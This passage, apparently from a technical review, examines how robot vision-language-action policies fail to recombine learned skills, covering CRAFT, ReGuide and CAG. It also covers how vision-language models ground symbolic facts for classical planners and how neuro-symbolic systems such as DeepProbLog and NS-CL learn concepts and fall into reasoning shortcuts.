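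Their remedy, counterfactual action guidance (CAG), runs the model with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω · (a_with − a_without)

Suppose the gripper would move 4 cm to the right without the instruction and 2 cm with it. At ω = 1.5, CAG moves it 4 + 1.5 × (2 − 4) = 1 cm. With a separately trained network for the no-instruction case, CAG raised π0.5's success on the 50 instructions from 13.2% to 21.7%. CAG cannot help much if the instruction barely changes the model's output, because it only amplifies that change.

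More varied demonstrations also help, sometimes even when only a few are added. In a real-robot experiment, Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 20 demonstrations of each scene's main task and zero, one or two of each alternative. Across four alternative tasks, it succeeded in 3, 8 and 22 of 40 runs, respectively. With CAG, it succeeded in 8, 20 and 30. Recording two extra demonstrations per pairing takes little work when there are 12 pairings, but a household has far more objects and places to put them.

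### Training on instructions nobody demonstrated

Yang and colleagues' method, CRAFT, creates training examples for the missing pairings from existing demonstrations. Suppose a recording shows the robot carrying the yellow cube to the yellow plate. CRAFT keeps the camera image and changes the instruction to name the green plate. Nobody recorded what the arm should do next in this situation. Other recordings show the robot placing a cube on the green plate, but copying their movements would not work because the arm was in a different position.

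CRAFT gets round this by splitting the information that the vision-language model passes to the action expert, the network that generates movement. One part, z_skill, draws on both the image and the instruction, and should represent the step required now, such as placing on the green plate. The other part, z_state, draws on the image alone. CRAFT takes z_skill from the altered example, combines it with z_state from a real green-plate recording r, and trains the model to predict the movement in that recording:

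L_change = E ‖ v(A_r^τ; z_state from r, z_skill from the altered example) − u_r ‖²

As in ordinary flow matching, A_r^τ is the recorded movement blended with noise, v is the direction the network predicts, and u_r is the correct direction. The action expert's weights stay fixed for this term, so the loss can fall only if z_skill comes to represent "place on the green plate", even though the image it came from shows a yellow cube on its way to the yellow plate. When the robot is in use, the network combines that z_skill with the z_state of the scene in front of the robot.

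A further loss term, L_preserve, trains the model to make the original movement when a change of instruction should have no immediate effect. For example, which plate comes next does not matter while the arm is still reaching for the yellow cube. Finally, a contrastive loss makes z_skill interchangeable between recordings of the same skill and distinct between different skills.

The table gives percentage success rates on the held-out combinations. "LoRA" trains small matrices added to the vision-language model and leaves the original weights unchanged. "Skills in sequence" fine-tunes the model on separate skills, then gives it one instruction at a time. A hand-written rule switches to the next skill based on the state of the gripper.

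| Method | π0.5, two skills | π0, two skills | GR00T, two skills | π0.5, three skills | π0, three skills | GR00T, three skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 8.4 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| LoRA | 46.3 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 15.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Skills in sequence | 25.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| CAG | 66.5 | 6.8 | 4.9 | 21.8 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| CRAFT | 84.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 62.6 | 40.7 | 31.9 |

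CRAFT kept success on the trained combinations at 94% or higher. On a real robot arm, with 20 demonstrations per same-colour pairing, π0.5 succeeded on the held-out pairings in 9 of 60 runs after full fine-tuning and in 43 of 60 with CRAFT. Both versions succeeded in 19 of 20 runs on the trained pairings.

Nearly all of the gain comes from the altered instructions, and both kinds are needed. In π0.5's two-skill test, the new architecture with the contrastive loss scored 0.3%. Adding L_preserve raised this to 0.4%, adding L_change instead raised it to 14.7%, and adding both raised it to 84.2%.

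The "skills in sequence" result matters for any system in which a planner calls learned skills, because correct sequencing does not help much if each skill works only in the circumstances of its demonstrations. The robot received the right steps in the right order, one at a time, and still failed in about three-quarters of runs or more. In training, it had only been shown placing a blue cube on a blue plate, so the step "place on the green plate" was itself unfamiliar when the gripper held a blue cube.

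CRAFT's scores also need careful interpretation. Its altered instructions name the 12 pairings missing from the demonstrations, which are the same 12 used in the test. The model is therefore trained on the test instructions, though never with a demonstration of the complete task. The engineers also specify that every task consists of picking and then placing, with one object for each step, and a vision-language model marks where one step ends and the next begins. This is much the same structure as Pick(cube) and Place(plate), supplied during training instead of at run time. CRAFT is good evidence that a network can absorb such a structure, but provides little evidence of whether it would discover one. Finally, the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint by its success on the held-out combinations and reported the same runs, so all the scores in the table are probably a little high.

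Even with this help, the models succeed more often on some combinations than on others, whereas an operator with variables would treat them all alike. Putting the red cube on the green plate worked in 90.7% of π0.5's runs but only 30.7% of GR00T's. In the three-skill test, most of GR00T's successes came from two of the six combinations. One was the red cube, blue plate and blue button, and the other was the blue cube, red plate and red button. In both, the plate and button are the same colour, as they always were in training. GR00T seems to have learned to treat the cube's colour as independent of the plate's, but not the plate's as independent of the button's.

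### Wrong target or bad movement

A robot that fails to put the wine bottle on the stove may have gone to the wrong place, or it may have gone to the right place and fumbled. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Where, Preserving How*, write the chance that a stage of the task succeeds as a product of two factors:

Pr(success) = Pr(reaches the right target) × Pr(success, given that it got there)

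Their system, ReGuide, mainly addresses the first factor and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. It adds up the displacements in the policy's next chunk of actions to predict which object the gripper is heading for. If that is the wrong object, ReGuide steers the gripper to a position and angle near the right one, typical of those just before a grasp in the training demonstrations. It then discards the rest of the old chunk and returns control to the policy, which continues from the new camera image. ReGuide can intervene again if the robot carries the object towards the wrong destination.

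Zhang and colleagues tested this on 16 altered LIBERO tasks, with 50 runs each. Each alteration changed the destination, the object to be moved or the surrounding scene, or introduced an object the robot had never handled. π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of runs on its own and in 94.5% with ReGuide, which in this test took the objects' true positions from the simulator. When ReGuide instead used a depth camera and an object detector, the success rate was 87.5%. The version of CAG without extra training reached only 41.4% on the same tasks and lowered success on unaltered tasks from 94.0% to 81.4%.

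ReGuide also constrains the robot's movements after handing back control and sometimes completes the release, so its total does not measure the policy's skill alone. In a simpler experiment that better isolates this skill, the researchers moved the gripper once to the position before the grasp and then left π0.5 to finish unaided. On eight of the altered tasks, it grasped the right object in 95.8% of runs, up from 64.5%, and completed the task in 66.5%, up from 34.0%. Evidently, π0.5 could still grasp objects in the altered tasks but often could not carry and place them. With a can of soup on an unfamiliar kitchen table, it went from never grasping the can to always grasping it, but failed to get it into the basket in all 50 runs.

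The policy's learned movements still contributed to success. When the researchers kept ReGuide but replaced the policy's actions after the first return of control with a fixed routine that lowers and closes the gripper, success fell from 94.5% to 38.1%. Other models had weaker learned movements. With ReGuide, GR00T N1.7 and OpenVLA-OFT each put a moka pot on a plate in only 2 of 50 runs, compared with 49 for π0.5.

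On a real robot arm, ReGuide raised π0.5's success on new pick-and-place pairings from 7 to 53 out of 60, and on new pushing tasks from 0 to 20 out of 20. ReGuide needs the objects' dimensions, statistics from the demonstrations, and a separate module that identifies the object and destination in the instruction. The combined system recombines well because engineers have put the targets and stages outside the network, where they can vary independently, but the policy itself is no better at recombining than before.

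### What the laboratories held out

Robotics companies report more impressive results than moving a cube to a different plate, but with much less control over what the robot had already learned. Ai and colleagues asked Physical Intelligence's π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which they had collected no demonstrations. Given only that request, the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then used the instructions from several such sessions to train a higher-level model to give the steps, so the robot could do the task without a person.

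After a long search, Ai and colleagues found that the training data included two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with related material from DROID, an open dataset. They had held out the task as a whole, but training still included some of its parts and information from the web about air fryers. The person who coached the robot also supplied the order of the steps, which a planner would otherwise have to work out.

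π0.7's developers ran another test that is closer to Yang and colleagues' experiment. In their training data, rubbish always went into the rubbish bin and dishes into a tub, and they asked the robot to do the opposite. π0.7 did this much better than its predecessors, so a strong habit in the data does not always defeat the instruction. Moving food from the microwave back to the fridge, the reverse of another trained task, depended on also giving the model a generated picture of the intended result. Overall, success on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot was between 60% and 80%, compared with over 90% on many familiar ones. Variety in the data seems to be an important reason. Removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on short new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. The developers acknowledge that in a dataset this large they cannot say definitively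 which tasks are new.

Li Yuan (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes how researchers at the robotics company Generalist taught its GEN-1.5 model to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana flat against the table and swept with it. Given a dustpan instead, it used its other hand to push the blocks on, then tipped them into the bowl. The researchers had excluded the use of these two tools in this task from the training data, but the model may still have seen similar examples. The previous model, GEN-1, had already learned from more than 500,000 hours of data.

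GEN-1.5 can also attempt a task after watching one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no change to its weights. A person performs the task with two hand-held grippers, and the robot then tries it with the objects in new positions. Generalist compares this to reminding the model of something it can almost do already. On that description, the model uses the demonstration to select and adapt movements it has largely learned, which is a different ability from combining separate skills into a new sequence.

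General-purpose models have also started to control robots. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with very good results after five iterations. This is a striking use of an unfamiliar body, but it is hard to treat as a test of recombination because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in the training data, and the demonstration included no trained task for comparison.

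Fine-tuning is still the normal way to get a working robot, and it is also where Yang and colleagues found the largest failures. Physical Intelligence says its newest models need less data to adapt to a customer's task, but less data can also mean fewer pairings of objects and destinations. If each product always goes into the same bin in a warehouse's demonstrations, the model has no reason to use the bin's name, just as the coloured cubes gave it no reason to use the plate's name.

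## Turning camera images into facts for a planner

An operator with variables applies to any cube or plate, but a planner can use it only when given the facts that are currently true. Suppose a robot has to move an apple from the fridge to a bowl. The planner needs facts such as Inside(apple, fridge), Open(fridge) and HandEmpty, but the camera supplies only a grid of coloured pixels. The planner cannot check the list of facts it receives. If the list wrongly puts the apple on the table, the planner will produce a plan to pick it up there, which is valid given the list but doesn't match where the apple is.

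### From pixels to a list

The system has to find the objects before it can work out how they relate to each other. An open-vocabulary detector takes an image and a word such as "apple", and draws a box around each match. A segmentation model narrows each box to the object's pixels. A depth camera measures the distance at those pixels, which gives the object's position and size in three dimensions.

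Each object also needs a name that stays with it. If there are two apples, the one named apple_1 has to keep that name when the robot sees it from the other side of the kitchen. Otherwise a fact about one apple ends up attached to the other.

Relations are harder, because they depend on where two things are relative to each other, and a single photograph shows depth poorly. Some relations are also hidden, as when the fridge is closed and no image can show whether the apple is in it. Since missing facts count as false, the planner will plan as if the fridge were empty if the system lists only what is visible. To avoid this, the system can carry over the apple's location from an earlier image, or record it as uncertain and use a planner that accepts uncertainty.

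### Detectors, scene graphs and yes-or-no questions

Once a detector has located the objects, engineers can write the relation tests by hand. In the system that Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues (2026) describe in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception*, On(x, y) holds if x's centre lies just above y's supporting surface, and Inside(x, y) holds if x's bounding box fits within y's. Such rules are fast and easy to read, but they depend on accurate boxes and on thresholds that suit the scene. A box around a fridge with its door open includes the empty space in front of the shelves, so an apple held there would count as inside. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses an even simpler rule, under which an object is in the robot's hand if it is above a set height. This is reasonable over a bare table, but it would count an apple on a high shelf as held.

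A scene graph stores objects as nodes and their relations as edges, and a learned model can fill in the edges. *ESCA* (Huang, Keoliya and colleagues, 2025) builds one for agents that plan with a language model. The language model first picks the objects and relations that matter for the instruction, because a complete scene graph in the prompt can make the agent perform worse. A detector and a segmentation model then find the objects, and a model called SGClip scores the relations. To judge whether one object is behind another, the system crops the image to the pair and tints each object a different colour to mark its role. SGClip then compares the phrase for that relation with "no relation" to estimate the probability that the relation holds.

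Huang and colleagues manually inspected 60 navigation tasks attempted by an agent using the open model InternVL-2.5. Perception errors, such as failing to recognise a kettle, fell from 69% to 30% with ESCA. Elsewhere in the paper, the 69% is described as a share of the agent's failures. If both figures are shares of failures, perception stopped being the main cause of failure, but we can't tell from them how many errors ESCA prevented. ESCA works from flat images, which limits its judgement of depth. *A Multi-Modal Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Spatial Reasoning-Based Visual Grounding in Robotics* (Jahangard, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) adds 3D point clouds to its scene graph.

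A general-purpose VLM can also judge relations without a separate model for them. A template turns the fact into a question, such as "Is the apple inside the fridge?", and the VLM answers yes or no. This works for any relation that someone can put into words, but it can require many questions, since ten objects already allow 90 of the form "Is x on y?".

In *SYMBOLIZER* (Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum, 2026), the VLM first lists the objects and their types, then fills in a form for the relations between them, instead of answering a separate question about each possible fact. Each slot in the form accepts only listed objects of the right type. This rules out nonsense such as Inside(fridge, apple), but the facts can still be false, and an object missing from the list cannot appear in any of them.

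Azirar and colleagues compared SYMBOLIZER with ViLaIn, an earlier system that chains a detector, a captioning model and a language model. They measured F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a system lists false facts or leaves out true ones. On the three sets of photographs that ViLaIn's developers had published, ViLaIn scored 0.62, 0.85 and 0.64 for relations, and SYMBOLIZER scored 0.98, 1.00 and 0.97 with the same Gemini model. Azirar and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that pass from one stage of the chain to the next. Simulated kitchens were harder, and there the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro found every object but scored only 0.85 for relations.

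### How errors add up

Suppose a plan depends on 20 facts, and the system judges each one correctly 98% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

So at least one fact is wrong in a third of scenes. With 120 facts, the chance that all are correct drops to 9%, and raising it to 90% would require 99.9% accuracy per fact.

Real errors often share a cause. If the detector mistakes a tomato for the apple, Inside(apple, fridge), On(apple, table) and Holding(apple) may all be wrong, and a dark image can cause errors in many facts at once. Shared causes concentrate the errors in fewer scenes, which leaves more scenes with no errors. At 98% accuracy per fact, the chance that all 20 facts are right could be anywhere from 60%, if no two errors ever occur in the same scene, to 98%, if the errors always occur together.

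The calculation applies only to facts that the plan needs, since a mistake about a spoon may not harm a plan for the apple. If a precondition is wrongly marked false, the planner rules out an action that the robot has to take, and if one is wrongly marked true, the robot attempts something impossible, possibly repeatedly.

### Judging facts or choosing actions

*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a VLM is more useful for judging facts or for choosing actions. When the VLM chooses actions, it receives an image and a goal and replans after every step. When it judges facts, a classical planner chooses the actions. The VLM answers a question about every possible visible fact in the opening image, then checks each action's preconditions before the robot acts and its effects afterwards. After any mismatch, the VLM produces a new list of facts and the planner makes a new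 plan.

The benchmark has 75 tasks with coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated home, at three levels of difficulty. Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full comparison on the best five. With the blocks, the models solved 46% of tasks by judging facts and 9% by choosing actions. In the home, they solved 5% by judging facts and 34% by choosing actions.

Accuracy on individual facts explains much of this. The strongest models were nearly perfect at judging whether one block was on another. In household tasks, they were less than 90% accurate at judging whether things were open, within reach or next to each other. One episode can require up to 120 such judgements. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering gave no consistent improvement.

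The home result is weak evidence that VLMs plan well from images. Both methods received facts from the simulator about out-of-sight objects, and labels distinguishing identical objects. With blank images in place of the real ones, one model planning directly still solved 24% of the home tasks, the same as before, but its score with the blocks fell from 16% to 4%. The text and general knowledge of homes were apparently enough for that model to reach its home score.

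The ranking also depends on the model. Azirar and colleagues reran both methods with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a low-cost Google model, and the ranking reversed in both settings. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Tasks | Five models, choosing actions | Five models, judging facts | Gemini, choosing actions | Gemini, judging facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 22 | 67 | 96 | 80 |
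| Blocks, medium | 6 | 47 | 92 | 20 |
| Blocks, hard | 1 | 24 | 44 | 0 |
| Home, simple | 58 | 11 | 8 | 44 |
| Home, medium | 27 | 1 | 0 | 48 |
| Home, hard | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Results from one model can't explain the reversal, but they show that having models judge facts for blocks and choose actions in homes is not a general rule. SYMBOLIZER solved 92%, 88% and 40% of the home tasks, but these scores don't test its vision because it took the starting facts from a written description.

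### Writing the whole problem in PDDL

A VLM can write the planner's input instead of answering separate questions. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) gave a VLM images, a goal in ordinary language and a PDDL file that defined the predicates and operators. The VLM had to write a second file for a classical planner, containing the objects, the starting facts and the goal.

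They tried five ways of producing this file. The VLM wrote it directly, or after a caption, or after a scene graph, or after labelling every possible fact true or false, either all together or one at a time. As a baseline, the VLM wrote the plan itself. The models were GPT-5.2 and the open Qwen3-VL-235B, and there were three test sets:

- an existing set of ten simulated block problems
- 102 problems with real blocks, each with four photographs from a moving robot arm, some of them blurred or partly blocked, and plans of 12 steps on average
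- 150 simulated household tasks, with four to six images each on average

Direct plan writing did poorly throughout, and all five translation methods beat it with both models on every test set. Every PDDL file compiled, so grammar was not the obstacle. The main weakness was missing facts. In one of GPT-5.2's pipelines, 89% of the starting facts in the file were correct, but the file contained only 80% of the true ones. A typical file would state that a block was on the table but omit that nothing was on top of it, and the planner could not move the block without that fact.

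Qwen did clearly worse on the file's starting facts than on its objects or goal, while GPT-5.2 did at least as well on starting facts as on goals. He and colleagues conclude that difficulty recognising relations holds back weaker models, and that stronger models have largely overcome this problem but still struggle with complex scenes spread over several images. The conclusion rests on one model of each kind, but it fits the finding that writing a caption first helped Qwen and did little for GPT-5.2, which apparently needed less help to read the scene.

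The household result seems to contradict ViPlan, where choosing actions worked better in the home, but the baselines differed. He and colleagues' baseline had to write the entire plan at once, while ViPlan's could try again after each step with feedback on what had failed. He and colleagues also selected images that together showed every relevant object, which a robot would not have if it first had to find the apple.

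### Looking again and testing by touch

Asking the same question several times is the easiest way to catch an error, but it helps less when the answers share errors. If five answers had independent errors, a majority vote would raise an accuracy of 98% to about 99.99%, and all 20 facts would be right 99.8% of the time. Errors in five answers about one image are far from independent, because if a milk carton hides the apple, rewording the question will not reveal it.

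Oloo and colleagues' robot can move to get a better view. It asks a VLM five versions of each question, such as "Is the cup on the table?" and "Is the cup resting on the table surface?". If the answers disagree, or the VLM judges the view inadequate, the VLM suggests a direction such as "left" or "closer", and the robot takes a new image from there. In 100 trials of four household tasks with a real robot, this system succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 76% and 69% for two earlier systems. Oloo and colleagues report that most of its failures were in manipulation. The earlier systems differ in other ways too, and one has no motion planning, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to the extra views.

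Touch can settle some questions that another photograph cannot. If the gripper's fingers close completely, there is no apple between them, even if the image appears to show one. A touch sensor is a useful check on a camera because the two rarely fail for the same reason. Oloo and colleagues leave physical probing to future work. A failed action is also evidence, but it only helps if the system draws the right conclusion from it. When Merler and colleagues included the failed action and the preceding answers in the next questions put to the VLM, success stayed at 47% with the blocks and rose from 4% to 5% in the home.

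A system can also keep the uncertainty instead of settling each fact at once. Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, let the VLM answer "true", "false" or "null", where "null" means that the image does not show enough. Their system, RoVLaP, reads off the probabilities the VLM assigns to "true" and "false" and rescales them to add up to 1. If p is the resulting probability of "true", each new image updates the odds that the fact holds:

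new odds = old odds × p / (1 − p)

A "null" answer counts as p = 0.5, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Starting from even odds, two images with p = 0.8 give odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. The rule treats every image as independent evidence, so a mistake repeated on two nearly identical images counts twice.

RoVLaP then multiplies the probabilities of the separate facts to get the probability of each complete state, and excludes impossible combinations. This assumes the facts are independent, which Azran and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. Next, RoVLaP collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and looks for one plan that works from all of them. Suppose a radio behind the gripper leads RoVLaP to estimate a 60% probability that the robot is holding a book. A system that treats each fact as either true or false would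 plan as if the robot were holding it. With a threshold of 80%, RoVLaP has to look for a plan that works whether or not the robot is holding the book.

Azran and colleagues tested this on ViPlan's home tasks after removing the supplied facts about hidden objects. With GPT-4.1, RoVLaP solved 87% of simple tasks, 57% of medium ones and 67% of hard ones. A classical planner using yes-or-no judgements solved 40%, 21% and 0%, and GPT-4.1 solved 20%, 7% and 33% when it chose the actions itself. These percentages could have come from as few as 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard runs, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain. On medium and hard tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid no more often than the yes-or-no system's, so its advantage there must have come later, as the robot acted and saw more.

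The researchers also prove that repeated looks at an unchanging scene will eventually lead to a plan that, according to the operators, works from the true state. The proof requires the VLM to favour the right answer by some minimum margin whenever the relevant fact is visible. A VLM that mistakes the radio for a book from every angle breaks that condition, and more images would only make the system more confident in the error.

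### Facts that an image does not show

Some facts that a planner needs leave no visible trace. The oil cap is screwed onto the engine both before and after an oil change. As with returning the eraser to the bin, the goal is already true at the start, so the planner can return an empty plan. The description needs a predicate like IsOpenedOnce(cap), which depends on what has happened rather than on how the engine looks.

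*PDDL-ART* (Kamale and Berenson, 2026) gives a VLM two tools for such cases. One measures distances between objects, which helps determine facts such as whether the gripper is holding a nut. The other looks up the most recent truth value of a fact, so the system can retain what an earlier action established. The VLM decides when to use each tool, which objects to measure and what distance counts as close enough.

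These tools are part of a larger system that writes all the PDDL, including the predicates and operators, from one demonstration, a description of the task and a list of action names. It first checks that the files are valid, that a planner can find a plan, and that the starting facts match the opening image. It then runs the plan in simulation and finds the part of the demonstration where the gripper moved most similarly. For each action, the VLM judges the preconditions and effects in both recordings, and the system makes a correction if the judgements disagree.

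Kamale and Berenson ran six simulated tasks ten times each with GPT-5.5. PDDL-ART produced a plan that matched the demonstrated task in 93.3% of runs, compared with 78.3% when the same model reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. The gap was largest for changing an oil filter, where PDDL-ART scored 80% and step-by-step reasoning scored 30%. Both methods scored 100% on three of the six tasks.

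Without the simulated run and the comparison with the demonstration, PDDL-ART scored 76.7%, slightly below direct planning. Those checks were therefore essential, but no test separates the effect of the tools from that of seeing the plan run. The distance tool's task is also easier than it would be in a kitchen, because the system receives the recorded position of every relevant object. A robot with only a camera would first have to estimate those positions, and errors in the estimates would carry over into the facts.

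## Training perception and reasoning together

SYMBOLIZER, RoVLaP and PDDL-ART all rely on pretrained vision models. An older approach trains the vision network inside the reasoning system and needs labels only for the final answers, which reduces the labelling work. To train a network directly on facts such as Inside(apple, fridge), people have to label thousands of photographs according to whether the apple is in the fridge. Final answers are often easier to collect. For example, a shop's till already records the total of every bill. If engineers know the rule that connects the facts to the final answer, they can use it to work out how the network's outputs should change.

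### Learning digits from their sums

The standard demonstration comes from Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*. Each training example consists of two images of handwritten digits and their sum, with no label on either digit. For each image, a network outputs ten probabilities, one per digit. The rule for addition is a line of code in DeepProbLog, a logic programming language that accepts a network's outputs as the probabilities of facts. If the label is 8, the program adds up every way of reaching it:

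P(sum = 8) = Σᵢ P(first = i) · P(second = 8 − i), for i from 0 to 8

Take images of a 3 and a 5, and a half-trained network with these outputs (all other digits have probability 0):

| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The pair 3 + 5 contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, the pair 5 + 3 contributes 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, and 8 + 0 contributes nothing. The total is 0.33, and training changes the network to raise this total.

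In the formula, a small increase in P(first = i) raises the total by P(second = 8 − i) times that increase. For the first image, this factor is 0.5 for "3", 0.3 for "5" and 0 for "8". The probabilities must add up to 1, so they cannot all rise. With the usual output layer, a digit's score rises only if its factor is larger than the current total of 0.33. Training therefore raises the score for "3", lowers it for "8" and lowers it very slightly for "5". These changes are correct because the image shows a 3, although nobody labelled it as one.

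The training signal reinforces any digits that fit the sum, whether or not they are right. If the network had started out favouring 5 for the first image and 3 for the second, the same example would have strengthened both mistakes. Other examples have to correct them, such as two images of 3s with the label 6, for which a network that classifies every 3 as a 5 would get 10. If the network consistently assigns the value f(d) to digit d, fitting the label for a pair of equal digits requires f(d) + f(d) = 2d, so f(d) = d. When the training set includes such a pair for every digit, only the correct assignment fits all the labels.

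DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate than an ordinary network that sorted pairs of images into the 19 possible sums. A fairer comparison was a network that processed each image separately with the same weights, which came closer but still did worse. After training on single digits, DeepProbLog could add three-digit numbers with a small change to the program and no further training. Accuracy fell somewhat because one misread digit makes the sum wrong.

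The computation grows quickly with the size of the problem. Ten true-or-false facts have 1,024 combinations, and each extra fact doubles the number. DeepProbLog compiles the rule into a compact circuit to avoid listing them all, but Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, note that the calculation is still intractable in the worst case. They also describe abductive learning, which needs less computation. It finds the digits closest to the network's output that give the right sum, then trains on them as if they were labels. However, it is more likely to get stuck on a poor solution.

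### Learning concepts from questions

Addition has one fixed rule. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019), every question supplies a different one. The system, NS-CL, learned from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated images of cubes, spheres and cylinders with questions and answers. To answer "What shape is the red object left of the green cube?", it goes through these steps:

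1. A detector finds the objects, and a vision network turns each into a vector of features.
2. A parser translates the question into a program: find the green cube, find what is to its left, keep the red object, report its shape.
3. Each step of the program produces a mask, a list with one probability per object. With four objects, "find the green cube" might give (0.02, 0.95, 0.01, 0.03), and the next step starts from that mask.
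4. The last step compares the selected object with each possible shape and outputs the most probable one.

Every concept, such as "cube", is a learned vector. To decide whether object o is a cube, NS-CL converts the object's features into a shape vector and measures how closely it points in the same direction:

P(o is a cube) = σ((cos(ShapeOf(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and γ and τ are constants. Since the masks hold probabilities rather than yes-or-no choices, training can trace an error in the answer back through the program to v_cube and the vision network. The parser either picks a program or does not, so it learns by reinforcement instead, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

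This makes the start of training difficult, because the system needs both good concepts and a correct program to answer reliably. Mao and colleagues therefore began with short questions about single objects, then added questions about relations, then complex questions, and found this order essential.

NS-CL answered 99.2% of questions correctly when trained on all 70,000 CLEVR training images, compared with 99.1% for the best competing model. When trained on a tenth of the images, NS-CL scored 98.9% and the best competing model 68.4%. NS-CL had built-in operations for filtering and comparing objects, which the competing models had to learn. It also used a detector trained on 4,000 other images with boxes drawn round the objects, so it had supervision beyond questions and answers.

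NS-CL also did well on new combinations. In one test, the training cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow and the cylinders red, green, purple or cyan, and the test images swapped the two sets of colours. NS-CL scored 98.9%, but only when the networks that extract colour and shape were trained beforehand and frozen. Otherwise it learned to tell shapes by colour, much as the robots in Yang and colleagues' experiment learned to match each cube with a plate of its own colour. In another test, after training on small scenes and short questions, NS-CL scored 98.8% on scenes and questions of every size, compared with 91.9% for a rival system, TbD. The parsers of both systems had already seen the full range of questions, so the test measured how well they ran longer programs, not how well they understood longer sentences. On real photographs, NS-CL was only about as accurate as ordinary networks.

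### Extending concepts to robot actions

A robot needs to change a scene as well as describe it. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu (2026), in *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts*, propose a common format for objects, relations and actions, in which each concept has parameters, a short program and one or more neural networks. "Orange" has one parameter x, a program that filters objects, and a learned vector. "Left-of" has two parameters and a vector for the relation. The action "put-left-of" looks like this:

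- parameters: x, y
- precondition: holding(x)
- postcondition: left-of(x, y)
- controller: a learned network that produces the movements

This resembles a planning operator with a skill attached, except that the postcondition is itself a learned concept. A robot that has learned "left-of" from questions about pictures can use the same classifier to check whether it has put the orange cylinder to the left of the bottle. The robot can also learn object recognition and movement from separate data.

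There is less evidence for robots than for pictures. Mao, Tenenbaum and Wu review earlier systems and report no new experiments. One of those systems combined concepts that a network had learned from images with movement policies trained by reinforcement learning. Another used a pretrained vision-language model to recognise object properties and generalised better to unfamiliar objects and tasks than a conventionally fine-tuned model.

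Most systems of this kind rely on a fixed list of operations and concepts that an engineer wrote in advance. A language model can propose new concept names as requests come in, and each new name gets its own vector to train. Allowing loops and other ordinary programming constructs would make the programs more expressive but harder to pass an error back through. Researchers have also built separate systems for images, 3D scenes, motion and robots that share little with each other, so having a robot learn "left-of" once and use it everywhere is still mostly a proposal.

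### Right answers from wrong concepts

Reusing a concept is safe only if the network has learned what its name says. Consider a corridor with a light switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Write 1 for up and 0 for down, and the lamp follows exclusive-or (⊕). A network learns to classify photographs of the switches, with only the state of the lamp as a label. Here is what happens if it classifies every raised switch as down and every lowered one as up:

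| True positions | Lamp | Network's output | Lamp according to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The predicted lamp state is correct every time, because (1 − a) ⊕ (1 − b) = a ⊕ b, so training does not favour the correct classifier over the swapped one. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, in which the system gives accurate answers that obey the rule but gets the concepts wrong. More photographs will not remove it, since all four cases are already in the table, whereas more varied demonstrations can reduce the vision shortcut in robot policies.

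The shortcut does no harm if the robot only has to predict the lamp's state, but it causes errors when a planner uses the same classifier for another task. Suppose the robot is told to raise the left switch, which is down. The classifier labels the switch as up, so the plan contains no action and the switch stays down.

Marconato and colleagues give a more dangerous example. A car has to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights will still stop correctly every time. But if the same network is used in an ambulance with a rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are people in the road. The network's explanations are also wrong, since it would report stopping for a red light that was not there.

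Shortcuts become possible when different combinations of concepts lead to the same answer and the network is flexible enough to learn the wrong one. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) argues that this applies beyond DeepProbLog to any system whose training objective does not reflect the quality of the concepts. Marconato and colleagues cite many cases in research benchmarks but say it is hard to gauge how often shortcuts occur in real applications.

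### Remedies and their costs

The number of shortcuts depends partly on the network's design. If one network looks at both switches together, each of the four situations has two outputs that give the right lamp. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible classifiers, of which 15 are wrong. If the same network has to classify each switch separately, only the correct classifier and the complete swap remain. Getting rid of the swap takes extra information:

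| Remedy | Effect on the swap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Label some switches directly | Removes it | People have to label examples of each ambiguous concept |
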